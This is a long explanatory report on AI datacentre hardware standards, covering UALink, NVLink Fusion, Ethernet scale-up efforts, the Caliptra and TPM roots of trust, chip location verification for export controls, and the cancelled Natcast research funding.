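Meta, another of the largest buyers and a founder of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, has written its own protocol. In *MetaRoCE*, Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues (2026) announced in August that Meta was publishing it through OCP with working software and compliance tests. MetaRoCE also sprays packets, places them in memory out of order and tolerates losses. Unlike MRC, it can let the receiver choose where a message goes in memory. Vaidya lists another protocol that moves control from the switches to the network cards, Google's Poseidon.

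The largest buyers therefore agree on much of how an AI network should work but have not settled on a common protocol. This is a smaller problem for suppliers with programmable cards. AMD's *MetaRoCE* (2026) explains that AMD and Meta developed their protocol in software on the Pollara card and then moved it to the faster Vulcano without designing a new chip for it. AMD is also working on MRC and Ultra Ethernet.

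Programmable cards make it easier to support a new standard, but also cheaper for each large buyer to keep its own protocol. Smaller buyers would gain most from a single protocol, because they can't pay suppliers to write one for them. With MRC, a few large users got competitors to build a working protocol quickly. It would have a much stronger claim to being a common standard if a company outside the original group used it in a large cluster with cards from more than one supplier.

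## UALink and the attempt to match NVLink

MRC moves data between racks. Inside a rack, accelerators need a much closer connection, and Nvidia has sold its own, NVLink, since 2016. In May 2024 a group of Nvidia's rivals and customers began writing an open equivalent, UALink, and they published their first specification within a year. But in December 2026 the chipmaker Marvell cancelled its planned UALink-only switches in favour of Ethernet.

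### What NVLink does

A model with a trillion four-bit parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, but an Nvidia B200 GPU has less than 200 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore often split each layer of a model among several GPUs, which must exchange and combine their results before starting the next layer. A model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer makes 200 exchanges for each word it produces. These add 1 millisecond per word if each exchange takes five microseconds, or 0.2 milliseconds if each takes one microsecond.

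NVLink keeps these exchanges short by letting a GPU read and write other GPUs' memory with the same instructions it uses for its own. Each GPU's memory has its own range of addresses in a common numbering scheme. When a program on GPU 3 reads an address in GPU 17's range, the hardware sends a short request through an NVLink switch. GPU 17's memory system returns the data without interrupting the program running there. In a scale-out network, software usually has to set up each transfer and hand it to a network card, which works well for megabytes but is slow for a few dozen bytes.

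Remote memory looks local to the programmer, but it is slower. A B200 GPU can read its own memory at about 8 terabytes per second but receive only about 0.9 terabytes per second over NVLink, so programs have to keep most data near the GPU that uses it. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs over NVLink.

### How UALink works

AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced the UALink group in May 2024. AMD supplied a starting point based on Infinity Fabric, the link between its own chips. By the time the group became a formal consortium that October, Amazon and Astera Labs, which makes connection chips, had joined its leadership, and Broadcom had left it.

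Kurtis Bowman, the consortium's chairman, described UALink as "essentially the open equivalent of NVLink" in Converge Digest's *Q&A* (2026). A customer using UALink could combine processors, accelerators and switches from different companies, while a customer using NVLink has to buy the switches from Nvidia.

The consortium published version 1.0 of the UALink specification in April 2025. It supports up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod and 200 gigabits per second on each lane, a set of wires that carries one stream of data each way. The specification has four layers.

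| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Defines what one accelerator can ask of another: read, write, or change a value in a single uninterrupted step |
| Transaction | Packs requests and replies into units of 64 bytes |
| Data link | Groups those into units of 640 bytes, checks them for errors and resends damaged ones |
| Physical | Sends the bits over the same kind of electrical connection as Ethernet |

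The bottom layer saves money because UALink products can use cables and circuits that suppliers already make for Ethernet. The layers above it differ from Ethernet to reduce delay. For example, Ethernet's error correction works on blocks that each hold 640 bytes of data. UALink's units are the same size, so each fits in one block and the receiver can use it without waiting for a second block.

Bowman said current switch designs had 256 to 512 lanes. If each accelerator has 64 lanes and connects two of them to each switch, it needs 32 switches. With 512 lanes per switch, these can connect 256 accelerators. Any accelerator can reach any other through a single switch, and if a switch fails, each accelerator loses only 3% of its bandwidth. With one lane to each switch, 64 switches could connect 512 accelerators, but no connection would have a spare lane.

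### Computing inside the switch

Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. Its main addition was in-network computing, which lets switches combine the accelerators' results, as Ultra Ethernet 1.1 also does.

Suppose four GPUs have calculated corrections of 3, 5, 2 and 6 to the same number in a model, and all of them need the total. If each GPU reads the other three values, the network has to deliver 12 values and all four GPUs do the same sum. With in-network computing, the switch collects the four values, adds them once and returns 16 to every GPU.

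GPUs already have a better method than this for large tables of numbers. Each of the four can add up the values from all four for one quarter of the table, then send the result to the other three. If the table is one gigabyte, each GPU sends 1.5 gigabytes this way, compared with one gigabyte if the switch does the adding. With 72 GPUs, each sends 1.97 gigabytes without the switch's help, so using the switch nearly halves the amount each GPU sends.

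Bowman put the improvement at 15–20% for certain workloads. This is plausible, since a job that spends 35% of its time on such exchanges would take 17.5% less time if the switch halved that share. But he did not identify the workloads, and the estimate does not come from production systems, as he did not expect a full range of UALink products until around 2027. The feature also only brings UALink level with Nvidia. Bowman compared it to SHARP, Nvidia's version of the same technique.

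The other changes were meant to make UALink easier to adopt. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) describes separate specifications for managing UALink equipment and for chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package. An accelerator company can buy a UALink chiplet from a supplier instead of designing the connection itself. The consortium also separated the two lower layers from the protocol so it can move to 400 or 800 gigabits per lane without making customers change their software.

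By then the consortium had more than 115 members, but their support did not amount to orders. The UALink Consortium's *Statement of Support for the UALink™ 2.0 Specification* quotes five companies: AMD, Astera Labs, Google Cloud, Synopsys and UnifabriX. None of them set a date for running UALink in a data centre. Google, the only large cloud company of the five, praised the management tools in particular. It connects its TPUs with a link it designed itself.

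### Scale-Up Ethernet and ESUN

Broadcom, the largest maker of Ethernet switch chips, wanted accelerators to use Ethernet instead. In April 2025, the same month the first UALink specification came out, it published a design called Scale-Up Ethernet.

Ordinary Ethernet is poorly suited to reading memory because each packet carries a long header with addresses and other instructions. Broadcom estimated the header's length at 46 bytes and shortened it to as few as 10. In a packet with 256 bytes of data, this reduces the header's share from 15% to 4%. Broadcom also made the links resend damaged packets themselves and stopped senders from transmitting when the next device has no room. It began shipping Tomahawk Ultra, a switch chip with these features, in July 2025. Broadcom says data passes through the chip in 250 billionths of a second. The chip can also do some in-network computing.

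The Open Compute Project (OCP) took up the idea of connecting accelerators over Ethernet in October 2025 with a group called Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). Its founders were AMD, Arista, Arm, Broadcom, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. ESUN covers how Ethernet switches format and forward data between accelerators without losing it. Each company decides what its accelerators put inside the packets.

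That narrow scope explains how both Nvidia and AMD could join. ESUN does not require Nvidia to open NVLink, and Nvidia sells Ethernet switches that could follow the specification. AMD could gain more suppliers of switches that can carry its traffic.

### UALink over Ethernet

AMD combined UALink with Ethernet. Its accelerators wrap UALink requests in Ethernet packets and send them through ordinary Ethernet switches, which read only the Ethernet header. The receiving accelerator unwraps the packet and handles the request as it would on a native UALink network, so programs can use the same instructions on either network.

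Helios is AMD's first complete rack of accelerators and its answer to Nvidia's racks. *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026) reported in June that the first Helios systems connect their MI455X accelerators using UALink over Ethernet. AMD needed this approach because Ethernet switches were available before native UALink switches reached the market.

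Shilov warned that Ethernet's disadvantages could hamper Helios's performance. Wrapping UALink traffic in Ethernet adds a header to every packet, and an Ethernet switch has circuits for many functions that a pod of accelerators never uses. The switch also does not perform UALink's version of in-network computing, though it may have its own. How much this slows real models is uncertain without a test of the same accelerators on both kinds of switch.

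### NVLink Fusion

Nvidia responded to these efforts by partly opening NVLink. In May 2025 it announced NVLink Fusion, a program to license the link to other chip companies. A licensee can connect its own processor to Nvidia's GPUs, or its own accelerator to Nvidia's NVLink switches. Licensees get a mature technology and rack design without waiting for a consortium.

An NVLink Fusion licensee cannot choose its switch supplier or vote on the next version of NVLink. At launch, a licensee's system also had to include some Nvidia chips alongside its own. These terms protect Nvidia from some of the losses that a common standard can cause a market leader. If a cloud company replaces Nvidia's GPUs with its own accelerators but connects them with NVLink, Nvidia still sells it the switches.

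NVLink Fusion attracted several of UALink's supporters. Marvell, Astera Labs and Synopsys were among the first partners, and Intel agreed in September 2025 to build processors with NVLink. That December, Amazon chose NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 accelerator. Amazon's choice probably hurt UALink most, because an open link needs customers that are cloud companies with their own accelerators.

### Why firms joined several camps

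The table lists the main commitments that companies had made by the end of 2025.

| Company | Groups joined | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | UALink, ESUN, NVLink Fusion | Sells connection chips and designs custom accelerators for customers that may choose any link |
| Astera Labs, Synopsys | UALink, NVLink Fusion | Earn money from connections, whichever standard wins |
| AMD | UALink, ESUN | Needs an alternative to NVLink and switches that are available soon |
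| Meta, Microsoft | UALink, ESUN | Buy accelerators in huge numbers and want several suppliers |
| Amazon, Intel | UALink, NVLink Fusion | Wanted an open link but also access to a working one |
| Broadcom | UALink until 2024, then ESUN | Leads the market for Ethernet switch chips |
| Nvidia | ESUN, and NVLink Fusion as its owner | Sells both NVLink and Ethernet switches |

Joining a standards group costs a large company very little compared with designing a new switch chip, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A supplier that is unsure which link will win can therefore join every group and wait to decide which link to design a chip for.

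Some products let a supplier put off choosing a standard even longer. In October 2026 Marvell announced a retimer that works with Ethernet, UALink and ESUN, according to ServerNews' *Marvell представила ретаймер и DSP-чип нового поколения для ИИ-кластеров* (2026). A retimer is a chip that cleans up a fading signal and sends it on, and one chip can serve all three standards because they use similar electrical signals. A switch has to interpret the requests it forwards, so a company that makes one for native UALink depends on customers adopting UALink.

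*Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver* (Liu, 2026) reports that Astera Labs expected demand for scale-up networks to make its Scorpio switch chips its biggest source of revenue by the end of 2026. Scorpio's growth is good evidence that customers want alternatives to NVLink switches, but much weaker evidence that they want UALink, because Scorpio began as a family of PCI Express switches.

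Bowman acknowledged in April that several approaches would coexist for a while. He compared the situation to the contest between CXL and Gen-Z, which ended when Gen-Z's backers moved to CXL. He expected real deployments to make the outcome much clearer within a year.

### Marvell cancels its UALink switches

In December 2025 Marvell told investors that it would support both UALink and Ethernet and expected to have a 115-terabit UALink switch in the second half of 2026, Converge Digest reported. At 200 gigabits per lane, that is enough for about 575 lanes.

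Marvell also bought XConn, which makes switches for PCI Express and CXL. Burke (2026), in *Marvell’s XConn Buy Yields a Two-Pronged Open Fabric Play Against NVLink*, thought the purchase made Marvell a natural partner for companies building open alternatives to NVLink. But he also thought UALink would not be a real market until a large cloud company deployed it widely, which Marvell could not bring about on its own. Burke works for Futurum, which advises many technology companies.

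No such customer had appeared by December 2026, when Marvell gave up its native UALink switches. The company will concentrate on UALink over Ethernet and other Ethernet-based products for scale-up networks, according to *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026). Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors that "Ethernet always wins" in networking.

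Marvell had plenty of money and strong demand for its custom chips and optical networking products. On December 1, Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026) reported quarterly sales of $3.16 billion and a forecast of about $3.9 billion for the next quarter. Marvell already sold Ethernet switches as well, which gave it an existing business to rely on and a reason to promote Ethernet.

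### Could Ethernet win with a bigger chip?

Marvell's decision seems hard to reconcile with Bowman's claim eight months earlier that an Ethernet switch needs three to four times as much silicon as a UALink switch and so uses more power. Burke likewise reported that UALink's supporters expected its switches to be cheaper.

A UALink switch chip could cost less to make than an Ethernet one and still cost more in total, because its design cost may be spread over fewer sales. Suppose each kind of chip costs $200 million to design, and that a UALink chip costs $1,000 to make while an Ethernet chip, with three and a half times the silicon, costs $3,500. If a company sells 50,000 UALink chips, each has to recover $4,000 of the design cost, bringing its total cost to $5,000. If it sells 500,000 Ethernet chips, because customers also use them in other networks, each has to recover only $400, bringing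 its total cost to $3,900. The UALink chip would become the cheaper one only if its sales passed about 69,000.

InfiniBand lost most of its potential suppliers for a similar reason. In March, Burke had compared NVLink to InfiniBand, as the faster technology that would give way to cheaper and more widely available rivals. By December, native UALink looked more like InfiniBand, since it too was a specialised network whose sales had to fund its own switches. NVLink's market is large enough to do that because Nvidia sells so many GPUs.

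The example leaves out electricity and the value of shorter delays, both of which would favour UALink. A switch that uses less power saves money for years, and a faster network keeps expensive accelerators busy. These advantages matter more in larger pods. But customers can benefit only if they can buy the switches, and AMD had to ship Helios before native UALink switches were ready. Bowman, UALink's chairman and a director at AMD, had partly anticipated this, as he expected some suppliers to make hybrid switches for both networks and others to make dedicated ones.

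AMD's decision not to use UALink switches in its first racks probably mattered a good deal to Marvell. AMD was the most obvious source of large orders for those switches, because Google had its own link, Amazon had turned to NVLink, and Meta and Microsoft were backing ESUN.

### What remains of UALink

The cancellation ended one supplier's plan for dedicated switches. Shilov goes further and writes that UALink as a whole is about to be replaced. That is a fair prediction for native UALink networks but less so for the protocol, because AMD's accelerators already use UALink requests over Ethernet and Marvell intends to support the same combination. The chiplet and management specifications could also remain useful to companies that build accelerators.

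Bowman expected accelerators, switches and ready-made circuit designs all to be available around 2027, which now looks optimistic. Other companies may still sell native switches by then, but customers that wanted a choice of supplier have lost a major one. They may hesitate to design a rack around a switch that only one or two small companies make.

Burke warned in March that Broadcom could largely control Ethernet-based scale-up networks, whereas UALink was meant to have many suppliers. Marvell's change of plan reduces this risk somewhat by adding a second large chipmaker that supports Ethernet. If ESUN succeeds, a customer should be able to replace Broadcom's switches with Marvell's without changing its accelerators. UALink's founders would then get much of the competition they wanted, though through a different standard.

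Customers are less likely to be able to mix different companies' accelerators freely, as UALink promised. Two companies' accelerators can share memory only if they use the same protocol for the requests inside the packets, which ESUN does not specify. This may matter little for now, because accelerators that work on the same layer of a model have to wait for the slowest one, so most customers fill a pod with a single type.

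### A common optical layer

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom back different protocols, but all three joined the March 2026 agreement on optical links for scale-up networks, called Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI). The other founders are Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

They could agree because OCI covers only how to send bits through a fibre. A laser and a light detector work the same way whether the bits make up an NVLink request, a UALink request or an Ethernet packet. Only the chips at either end have to interpret the bits. Nvidia can therefore use the same optical parts as its competitors and keep NVLink to itself.

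All six companies also need a replacement for copper in pods that span several racks. If each protocol had its own optical parts, suppliers would need separate production lines for each. Suppose the industry needs ten million optical links a year and three protocols share the market equally. With a common specification, a new supplier can compete for all ten million instead of one protocol's share of about 3.3 million. Buyers get more suppliers and probably lower prices.

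For Nvidia, the OCI agreement is the same kind of bargain as publishing its rack design. It will not let a customer plug an AMD accelerator into an NVLink switch, even if both use identical fibres and lasers. That would require a common protocol, which would make Nvidia's GPUs easier to replace, and Nvidia has not offered to adopt one.

UALink should be able to use such links too, because version 2.0 separated the physical layer from the protocol. The consortium can adopt new optical connections without rewriting the rest of the specification. Bowman said it was working with groups behind multi-source agreements to keep up with faster signalling.

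Marvell, which is not one of OCI's six founders, is also making its largest investment in optical parts. In November 2026 it agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers for optical networks, for $115 billion. A company that sells lasers can supply these networks whichever protocol its customers choose.

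## Shared security hardware, from the TPM to Caliptra

Nvidia keeps the NVLink protocol to itself, but it shares far more in security hardware. It develops Caliptra, a small block of circuitry whose complete design anyone may copy, with AMD, Google and Microsoft. Caliptra records which software a chip starts and lets an outsider check the record. PC makers began working toward the same goal in 1999 with a separate chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Some legislators and researchers now want AI chips to prove where they are or what they are computing.

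### How a chip proves what it started

A computer starts in stages. A small program built permanently into the chip loads a larger one, which loads the operating system. An attacker who replaces an early program can make the later ones give false reports, so security has to begin with hardware and code that nobody can change, which engineers call a root of trust.

Before each program runs, the previous stage measures it by computing a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the program produces a completely different hash. The root of trust adds each fingerprint to a protected register by a simple rule:

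new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

If the register starts at 0 and the machine loads a boot program B and then an operating system S, the register ends at hash(hash(0, B), S). Software can add to the register but can't reset it without restarting the machine. A malicious boot program can't remove its own fingerprint, which is added to the register before the program runs.

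Remote attestation lets an outsider check the result. The outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip, then returns the signature with a certificate from the manufacturer. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the value with the one that approved software should produce. The random number is new each time, so a compromised machine can't reuse an old answer.

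Attestation shows which programs started, but an approved program may still have bugs that an attacker can exploit later. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips.

### Twenty years of the TPM

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999 to give every PC a root of trust. In 2003 a new consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the work and published version 1.2 of the TPM specification. That version became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in 2009. TPM 2.0 followed in 2014, partly because the older version depended on a hash algorithm in which researchers had found weaknesses.

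Business laptops carried TPMs for years, but manufacturers usually shipped the chips switched off and few programs used them. They came to be used mainly for disk encryption. From 2007, Windows could keep the key to a disk in the TPM, which released it only if the machine had started the expected software, with no outside party involved. Remote attestation was harder to adopt because someone had to keep a list of acceptable fingerprints, which changed with every update from every PC maker. A cloud company with thousands of identical servers has a much shorter list to maintain.

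Microsoft eventually made the TPM standard on Windows PCs. It required TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 PCs from 2016, and in 2021 it required a TPM to install Windows 11. Many owners only had to switch on the TPM function already in their processors, but Microsoft did not support the upgrade on older machines without a TPM. As with Intel and CXL, adoption spread once a company that controlled a key part of the machine required the standard.

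### Who controls the owner's machine?

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002). The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson detailed the objection in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). A software company could use attestation to refuse service to any machine not running programs it approved. It could also encrypt customers' documents so that only its own word processor could open them, and customers who switched to a competitor would lose access to years of files.

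David Safford of IBM replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that the TPM only records the software a machine starts and does not block any of it. He added that the TPM was poorly suited to enforcing copy protection because it was not built to resist an owner with physical access to it.

Critics also worried that each TPM's unique key would let websites track its owner. The Trusted Computing Group responded in version 1.2 with direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is a genuine TPM without revealing which one. The group did not adopt "owner override", a proposal by Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to let owners choose what their machines reported. Owner override would have answered Anderson's main objection but made attestation useless to an employer or bank that needed a true report.

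Microsoft dropped most of Palladium, its plan for a protected part of Windows, which had caused much of the alarm. The locked documents that Anderson feared did not become normal on PCs, but milder controls did arrive. Since 2021 the online game Valorant has required an active TPM on Windows 11 machines to prevent cheating, and many banking apps do not work on phones whose owners have modified the operating system.

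### Why rivals share Caliptra's circuits

When a TPM is on a separate chip, an attacker with access to the machine can tamper with the signals between the TPM and the processor, which is a concern in data centres. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that publishes Caliptra's code, explains that a root of trust inside the processor is much harder to bypass. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of a large GPU, and runs in less than 200 milliseconds when the chip starts.

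Caliptra's founders announced the project through the Open Compute Project in 2022. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, it seems to have begun because Microsoft and Google wanted different kinds of root of trust. A chipmaker selling to both would have had to build and test two designs.

Caliptra's partners share the circuit description, known as RTL, and the firmware that runs on it, because a common written specification would have solved only part of this problem. Each chipmaker would still have designed its own circuit and made its own mistakes, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Anyone may use the RTL and firmware under a free licence, and CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to adopt the code without modification. Each company still does the physical layout for its own factory and has the finished chip certified.

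The founders also limited the block to a few functions so that they could agree on them. The core measures software, holds the chip's identity and signs reports. Version 2.0, from July 2025, added an optional subsystem that handles updates and recovery. It also added signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

Nvidia gives up little by taking part in Caliptra. Sharing a root of trust with AMD does not make Nvidia's GPUs easier to replace, whereas sharing a scale-up protocol would. Large cloud customers benefit from having one design to check instead of several.

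Anyone can contribute code to Caliptra or attend its meetings, but a committee of the four founders settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The founders also decide who may use the Caliptra name. Outside security firms have audited the circuits and firmware through an Open Compute Project programme. These audits matter more for a shared design, because a flaw the auditors miss will appear in the chips of every company that uses the design.

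It is less clear which AI chips carry Caliptra in 2026. CHIPS Alliance includes GPUs and other accelerators in its scope. It says Google and Microsoft are committed to using the block in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips, but it names no accelerator. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports growing use by cloud companies. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to include it.

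### What Nvidia's GPUs can already prove

Nvidia's GPUs can attest to their firmware without an industry-wide standard. Nvidia offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which uses a program on each server to collect measurements signed by the GPU. Nvidia's own attestation service compares these measurements with reference values and returns a pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of GPU but offers attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

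Intel sells a service that can also check this evidence, but it gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. That is acceptable to a customer who already trusts Nvidia, but an inspector enforcing a rule against Nvidia or its customers would want a more independent check.

| What an outsider might ask | Available in December 2026 | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with approved firmware? | Attestation on recent Nvidia GPUs; an open design in Caliptra | Reference values and checks that do not depend on the manufacturer |
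| Where is the chip? | Nvidia's software estimates this | Independent servers to measure distance, and a record of where each chip should be |
| What is the chip computing? | No common standard | Secure logs of its work, and a way for inspectors to check them |

### Proving where a chip is

American officials want to know whether AI chips sold to permitted countries have ended up in China. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers propose instead timing the chip's replies to a "landmark" server in a known place. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs and returns.

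No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. So

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Forwarding the messages through another computer near the server doesn't help the smuggler, because the messages still have to travel to the chip and back. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a busy network can also cause one.

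The method can rule out whole countries but can't identify a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, from *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that timed replies would help to produce leads, which inspectors would have to follow up in person. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be. Without such a record, a chip correctly located in Malaysia might still be held by someone who shouldn't have it.

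Chipmakers may not need new silicon to verify a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which predates Blackwell, and quotes a security researcher who found from Nvidia's documents that the necessary key is already in the processors. In November 2026 Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a chip-tracking bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eight months earlier the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible."

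Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, which can estimate a GPU's location. Nvidia has not given a start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This shows that the software works in ordinary data centres, but these customers had no reason to deceive it.

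### Proving what a chip computes

Some researchers also want chips to keep records of their use, so that governments could verify an agreement limiting the training of very large models. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to repeat short stretches of the declared training run. If the repeated work did not produce the stored fingerprints, the chip had been used for something other than the declared run.

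The sample can be small. If a secret training run uses 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. But the inspectors must know about all the chips, because they can't sample those in a hidden data centre.

Existing attestation can show that a server started a particular program, but not how many servers trained a model together or for how long. Shavit's method would need secure logging in the chip's firmware, and developers would have to let inspectors check their training without exposing trade secrets. The method is much further from use than location checks.

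### When the owner is the attacker

A cloud company uses Caliptra to protect its own chips from other people. Under an export rule or a treaty, the owner may be the one trying to cheat, and can work on the chip in private for years. Caliptra's designers did not plan for this, and their threat model covers an attacker who manipulates a chip's power supply or listens to its signals, but not one who opens the package and probes the silicon. Someone who extracted a chip's key that way could use it to make a computer in Singapore pass for a chip in Shenzhen. Safford pointed out much the same limit of the TPM in 2002, when the limit reassured owners.

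Owners' distrust of the hardware has also returned, this time between governments. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access, which Nvidia denies. An open design like Caliptra would let Chinese engineers inspect the circuit design themselves, but they would still need a way to confirm that the factory had built their chips to that design.

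### Who would pay, and what Congress may require

Estimates of the cost of location checks differ widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100–500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is only $12.50 a year per chip when spread over a million exported chips. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

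Nvidia currently provides its software for free, so using it mainly takes customers time and paperwork. CSET proposes that an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would require a fee or public money.

The Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose timed replies, on-site audits or another method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and owners who know the date can move chips beforehand.

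The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed, and that they expected to release the final text within days.

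The deadlines may still change. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department one year to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. On that timetable, if the law were enacted this month, the basic mechanism would be required by December 2027 and any stronger ones by about the end of 2030.

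## Governments, export controls and national standards

Governments can set rules for chips, as Congress may soon do with location checks. They can also fund a shared laboratory and later withdraw the money, or stop their companies from working on a standard with foreign rivals.

### A national chip research centre

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for American chip factories and $11 billion for research. Part of the research money was for a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a consortium of companies and government agencies that would develop prototypes, train workers and invest in startups. The Institute for Progress's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) called it the first American attempt at such a partnership since chipmakers formed SEMATECH in 1987.

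The centre was supposed to help companies with inventions they couldn't test in a factory. The Institute for Progress explained that startups often build prototypes with precise laboratory equipment and discover only after their early funding has run out that commercial machines can't make them reliably. Established chipmakers hesitate to test new materials on their own production lines because the materials might contaminate the lines. Both startups and chipmakers could run these tests at a shared factory-scale facility.

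The Commerce Department wanted an independent non-profit to run the centre, and in October 2023 a group of trustees incorporated one, later named Natcast. Work Shift reports that industry leaders had asked for a neutral organisation. Another reason, according to Natcast vice president Vivek Prasad in Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating The Challenges Of Group Design Projects*, was that a non-profit could learn to support itself after its first government funding ended. Imec had done this, and by 2024 it got 75% of its budget from industry, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025).

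On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the Commerce Department announced a ten-year award to Natcast of up to $6.3 billion. It had already awarded another $1.1 billion for chip packaging, according to *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* from NIST, the department's agency that manages the research money. Natcast registered 200 companies and universities as members and planned three facilities.

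| Facility | Purpose | Progress before cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| EUV Accelerator, Albany, New York | Give members access to EUV lithography machines, including the newest type by 2026 | The site's owner had an $825 million award and had begun hiring staff and buying equipment |
| Prototyping facility, Arizona | Test new materials, devices and packaging before mass production | Natcast had announced a preliminary award and paid for design work |
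| Design and Collaboration Facility, California | Bring members together to work on chip design and training | Natcast had chosen the location |

### Why the Commerce Department cancelled the award

In August 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Natcast that its agreement had never been valid. Lutnick (2025) argued that the department had created Natcast illegally and filled it with former Biden officials. He also objected that the agreement made it hard for a later administration to stop the payments.

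The legal argument rests on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, under which an agency may create a corporation to do its work only if Congress specifically authorises it. Private trustees had signed Natcast's papers, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel held that Commerce was the real founder because it had picked the committee that chose the trustees and given the trustees a guidebook of about 250 pages, with bylaws ready to file. The office's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) also notes that the CHIPS and Science Act expressly told the energy secretary to set up a non-profit but gave the commerce secretary no such instruction.

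The same office had earlier advised Commerce informally that the plan was lawful, while warning that the question was close. It now called that advice mistaken. It also gave little weight to Natcast's reliance on the agreement, because Natcast had drawn only $50 million of the $7.4 billion.

Natcast told its members that it was nonpartisan and had signed a long-term agreement in April 2024, well before the one that Lutnick described as "last-minute." It also stressed that its trustees were unpaid, and that the Commerce Department approved its budget and reviewed its work every week, month and quarter. This oversight was a good answer to the charge that nobody supervised Natcast, but it did little to meet the legal objection, because closer supervision made Natcast look more like part of the government. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in a footnote that too much control might break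 the 1945 law, while too little might unconstitutionally hand government power to a private body.

The legal problem was probably not the only reason for the cancellation. People who had worked with Natcast told Zhang that the Commerce Department stopped approving its plans in January 2025, seven months before Lutnick's letter. In December 2025 the department also cancelled a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an established industry consortium, for an institute on computer models of chip factories. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says officials told the office that the institute did not fit the administration's priorities. The department did not claim that this award was illegal. Natcast might therefore have lost its funding even with a sounder legal structure.

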